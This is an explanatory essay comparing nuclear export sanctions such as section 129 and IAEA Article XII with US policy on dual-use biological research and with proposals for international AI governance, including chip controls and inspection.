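Canada did not get the CIRUS reactor back by suspending nuclear cooperation with India. The reactor ran until 2010, 36 years after the suspension, according to the National Security Archive. In June 2010 the two countries signed a new nuclear agreement, according to NTI's chronology. The Tribune's *An end to 40 years of mistrust over nuclear aspirations* describes the later deal under which Canada agreed to sell India uranium.

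Withdrawing support worked better as a threat against countries that still wanted it. After the test, the United States and Canada threatened to withhold nuclear technology from countries that had not ratified the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, under which states without nuclear weapons promise not to acquire them. Italy, Japan and South Korea all ratified it soon afterwards.

The exporting countries also began to agree on common rules through what became the Nuclear Suppliers Group. In April 1977 Canada proposed making the group's guidelines binding, with a duty to suspend cooperation in serious cases, but they remained voluntary. *Pages 27-30 from FCO 66912* (2023), a summary of a British government file, notes that Canada's proposal would have meant changing "should" to "shall".

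In June 1974 Henry Kissinger, the US secretary of state, admitted to Canada's foreign minister that American safeguards on the heavy water had also been "lousy" (Digital Archive, 2014). Leventhal (2005), in *CIRUS Reactor's Role in a U.S.-India Nuclear Agreement*, argues that Congress would never have passed the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Act of 1978 without CIRUS and the discovery of the secret American role. The act required "full-scope" safeguards, which cover all of a country's civil nuclear sites, not only those a supplier helped to build. It also added the termination rule now in section 129 of the Atomic Energy Act.

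### Article XII and section 129

The IAEA's statute already had a termination rule when India tested its device, but the rule applied only to assistance provided through the agency or under its safeguards. The table compares this rule with the American one.

| | IAEA Statute, Article XII | US Atomic Energy Act, section 129 |
|---|---|---|
| Prohibited act | Using the help for any military purpose, or breaking the project's other conditions | Exploding a nuclear device, ending or materially violating IAEA safeguards, certain weapons-related work, and several others |
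| Who finds that it occurred | The agency's Board of Governors, after a report from inspectors | The President |
| Chance to correct it | A "reasonable time" | Only for weapons-related work, or for helping another state with it |
| Result | The Board may suspend help | Nuclear exports must stop |
| Waiver | None, because the Board can choose not to act | The President may waive the ban, subject to review by Congress |
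| Return of material | The Board may call for it | Left to separate cooperation agreements |

Under the IAEA Statute, inspectors report a breach to the Director General, who passes the report to the Board. If the Board agrees that a breach occurred, it must tell the country to correct it and must report it to all members, the UN Security Council and the General Assembly. The Board may suspend assistance and call for the return of materials and equipment only if the country fails to correct the breach fully within a reasonable time.

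VCDNP (2022), a research centre in Vienna, counted six cases of non-compliance with IAEA safeguards up to 2022. The IAEA has few ways to punish non-compliance. *IAEA safeguards sanctions* (Fischer, Szasz and Goldblat) notes that the agency's specific sanctions are limited to stopping or withdrawing nuclear help. A country with its own uranium and engineers may have little need for this help, and a country that has decided to build a bomb is unlikely to return equipment at the request of the agency's board.

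The statute's ban on "any military purpose" also has much the same weakness as India's promise to Canada, since a government can claim that its explosion is for digging canals. Section 129, which govinfo's *Title 42* sets out in full, avoids this problem by covering any nuclear explosion by a state without recognised nuclear weapons, whatever the state says it was for. Seismologists can usually detect an explosion from abroad, and nobody has to establish the government's intent. The rule applies only to acts after 10 March 1978, so it doesn't cover the Indian test that prompted it.

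Section 129 gives the President a lot of discretion, although it appears automatic. Exports stop only when the President finds that a prohibited act occurred, and the section sets no deadline for that finding. The President can also waive the ban if ending exports would seriously harm American non-proliferation goals or endanger national security. The President must send the waiver and the reasons for it to Congress, which has 60 days of continuous session to object.

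Until 2008, the two houses of Congress could block a waiver by passing a resolution without the President. They now must pass a joint resolution, which the President can veto, so in practice they need two-thirds of each house. Congress made this change in the law that approved American nuclear trade with India.

The United States must sign an agreement with the other country before most nuclear exports. Section 123 of the same act generally requires these agreements to give the United States the right to demand materials and equipment back if the other country explodes a nuclear device or ends IAEA safeguards. Canada had no such right that it could use to recover the CIRUS reactor in 1974.

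Section 129 bans nuclear exports to governments that sponsor terrorism, but makes a sensible exception for radiation monitors, seals, cameras and equipment for storing hazardous material safely, unless a country could use them to design or build reactors or weapons. A leak could harm people well beyond the sanctioned country, so the supplier has its own reasons to keep providing this kind of help.

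### The 2024 policy on biological research

Nuclear rules mostly call for withdrawing help after a breach. A funder of biological research can't wait for a breach, because the harmful product may be a new virus or a published method. US policy therefore requires scientists to assess certain projects before the government pays for them.

Dual-use research of concern is biological research that someone could misuse to cause serious harm with little or no modification. The White House science office published a policy on it in May 2024. The policy's main category covered projects that met three conditions: the work involved a pathogen or toxin on a defined list; the scientists expected or obtained one of nine kinds of result, such as making a pathogen spread more easily, resist treatment or infect new species; and reviewers judged that someone could misuse the work in this way. A stricter category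 covered work that might increase the danger from a pathogen capable of causing a pandemic.

Suppose a university team wanted to find out which mutations help a listed animal virus infect human cells. The lead scientist would check the proposal against the list and the nine results, and a university review committee would check it again. The team would then weigh the risks against the benefits and write a plan to reduce the risks. The plan might call for a weakened strain, a more secure laboratory, or a commitment to stop and report if the virus became unexpectedly infectious. The federal agency would have to approve the plan before the work could begin.

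This arrangement often let a funder narrow a project instead of refusing it. Most biologists could see from the list that they could carry on as usual. But a dangerous experiment on an unlisted organism could escape review, and the first reviewers worked for the university that would receive the grant.

### The 2025 suspension and the policy now in force

On 5 May 2025, the day before the 2024 policy was due to take effect, President Trump signed an executive order to replace it. The order concerned "dangerous gain-of-function research", which gives a pathogen new properties that could make it more harmful. Agencies had to end federal funding for such work in countries of concern, including China, and in countries without adequate oversight, and suspend it elsewhere until a new policy was ready. A scientist who broke the rules could lose current grants and be barred from federal life-science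 funding for up to five years, and the government could hold the scientist's employer responsible too.

The order allowed 120 days for the new policy, but the policy is dated 20 July 2026, more than 14 months after the order. In the meantime, agencies paused 40 projects, about half of them on tuberculosis, according to Huxiu's *美国高风险病原体研究新规引发科学界争议* (2026). Those projects stayed paused after the policy came out.

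Mondaq's *New Federal Policy Prohibits Certain Gain-of-Function Research And Restricts Certain International Projects* (2026) describes the policy as a move from lists to a broader assessment of risk. The policy can apply to any biological agent. Institutions must check all their current and proposed life-science research, including work that nobody considers risky. The penalties match those in the order, and false certifications may expose an institution to a fraud claim.

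The policy defines dangerous work by seven outcomes. These are making an agent more harmful, weakening immunity or vaccines, helping it resist treatment or avoid detection, making it more stable or easier to spread, changing what it can infect, making people, animals or plants more susceptible, and recreating an extinct or eradicated agent. Fleetwood, in *New Trump Admin Policy Permits Gain-of-Function Experiment Funding Under New Definition*, a critical blog post that quotes the policy, shows that funding depends on how likely such an outcome is:

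| Kind of research | Federal funding |
|---|---|
| Seeks or achieves a listed outcome, or has a "substantial risk" of achieving one | Prohibited |
| "Could potentially" result in a listed outcome | Allowed if an independent body reviews and recommends it |
| Designs new biological agents purely on a computer | Not prohibited |

For the first two kinds, the work must also be capable of causing significant harm to society. According to Huxiu, the policy also bars funding for "mirror life", engineered microbes whose molecules are mirror images of those in natural organisms.

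The policy may be hard to apply to tuberculosis research. A laboratory testing a new drug might expose tuberculosis bacteria to it and study the ones that survive, so that doctors know what resistance to look for. That experiment produces resistance to treatment, one of the seven outcomes. But critics point out that tuberculosis spreads slowly and doctors can treat it, so an accident would be unlikely to cause an epidemic. With a list, officials could have left tuberculosis off. Under the new policy, somebody has to decide whether each experiment could seriously harm society, and a scientist can't be sure of the answer before applying.

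Agencies had also stopped some antibody work that did not directly involve pathogens. SEJ's *New U.S. Rules On Risky Pathogen Research Draw Mixed Reviews* (2026) notes that even some supporters of tighter regulation fear the vague wording will complicate the rules. One of them, the epidemiologist Marc Lipsitch, told reporters that the policy could be too loose or too strict in practice. Gigi Gronvall, a biosecurity specialist, thought the policy was meant to discourage infectious-disease research in general.

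TAG24's *HHS and State Department curb virus research Trump blamed for Covid pandemic* reports that Jay Bhattacharya, who directs the National Institutes of Health, defended the policy as preserving the benefits of biology while defining the areas of greatest risk. The independent reviewers are an improvement, since an agency that wants to fund a project is a poor judge of its dangers. There is also a fair reason to pause first, since a funder can restart a paused project but can't undo a virus's escape. That justifies a short pause while someone checks the project, but not leaving tuberculosis research on hold for over a year, because the disease kills more than a million people annually and delaying research also harms people.

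### Proposals to use similar rules for AI

Several writers have proposed an AI version of the nuclear bargain, in which countries get help if they accept limits and inspection. The lawyer Cullen O'Keefe's "Chips for Peace" is named after Atoms for Peace, the 1950s American programme that promoted civil nuclear technology abroad. Under the proposal, participating countries would regulate their most advanced AI, share its benefits, and work together to stop countries outside the group from undercutting them.

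Barnett and Scher (2025) go further in *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*, calling for governments to build an "Off Switch", the technical, legal and institutional capacity to monitor dangerous AI work and stop it everywhere. Controls on specialised chips would be an important part of this. Barnett and Scher work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which believes that AI much more capable than people would probably cause human extinction. They expect that the switch will eventually be needed to halt AI development until researchers have good reason to think it can safely resume, possibly decades later.

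Barnett and Scher mainly offer a list of about 400 research questions, not a set of rules. They ask which computing governments would need to monitor during a halt, and whether sharing the benefits of AI could help persuade rivals to accept verification. They don't settle who would determine that a country had cheated. They argue that people who reject their view of extinction could still want an off switch for emergencies. Those people would probably set a much easier condition for restarting.

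The institute's later draft treaty would also restrict some AI research itself, including work on more efficient training methods. This is closer to the biological approach because it identifies research by what it might produce. The difficulty would be the same as with the tuberculosis experiments, since a better training method might let a small laboratory build a dangerous model but might also let a safety team do an experiment it otherwise lacks the resources for.

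The abandoned Diffusion Rule would have put a version of the nuclear bargain into law by requiring approved data centres abroad to accept conditions on security and training in return for large numbers of American chips.

### What inspectors could count and suppliers could take back

Nuclear inspectors can compare the plutonium a country declares with an estimate of how much its reactors could have made. As a rule of thumb, a reactor like CIRUS makes about a gram of plutonium a day for each megawatt of heat it produces. Running at its full 40 megawatts for 250 days a year, it would make about 10 kilograms a year, or 100 kilograms in ten years. U.S. Embassy Ottawa's *Technical Aspects of Indian Nuclear Text* (1974) reported that Canadian technical staff thought India's stock could be larger than that. If inspectors expect 100 kilograms and find 80, they know to ask about the other 20.

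AI has no equivalent of the missing 20 kilograms. Copying a model's weights leaves the original in place, so an inspector who finds it there can't tell whether the weights were stolen. Chips are easier to count, but a country could truthfully declare all of them and still use them to train a forbidden model.

Suppose a group of suppliers provides a country with 20,000 chips, on condition that it admits inspectors and trains no model above an agreed size. Under a rule copied from Article XII, inspectors who discovered a forbidden training run would report it to a board, which would order the country to stop. If the country refused, the suppliers would end deliveries and ask for the chips back. By then the country might have finished the model and stored copies elsewhere, which it would still have even if it returned every chip.

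Suppliers could avoid part of this problem by renting out the chips through the cloud instead of delivering them. Chips also become outdated much faster than reactors. India ran CIRUS for decades without Canadian help, but a country that wanted to stay near the frontier of AI would soon need new chips, so the threat of ending deliveries would matter more.

Biological research is a better comparison than nuclear cooperation for AI methods and results, because these cannot be returned in either field. For the same reason, it makes sense to review an AI project before funding it. The US government funds a large share of academic biology, so it can set conditions that most universities have to accept. But private companies pay for most work on the strongest AI models and could ignore conditions on federal grants. Grant conditions do not cover privately funded biology either, and the government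 would need a new law to control it. The government would also have to reconsider the biology rules' exemption for purely computational design if AI models became good at designing pathogens.

The speed of AI progress is a problem for both kinds of rule. The nuclear triggers in section 129 have needed little revision since 1978, because a nuclear explosion is as easy to recognise now as it was then. A list of dangerous AI capabilities could be out of date within months, given how quickly models went from failing UK AISI's Zero Energy test to passing it. If a board spent two years negotiating over a breach, as Canada did with India, the model in dispute would probably be obsolete before the board decided.

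Triggers based on conduct would last longer than capability thresholds. A country that hides a training run or turns inspectors away has broken its agreement, however capable its models are. But such triggers would miss a developer that follows every rule and finds that its new model is dangerous. Covering that case requires a capability threshold, which somebody has to keep current. A fixed revision date would help only if officials met it, and they missed a deadline in the 2025 order on biology by more than ten months.
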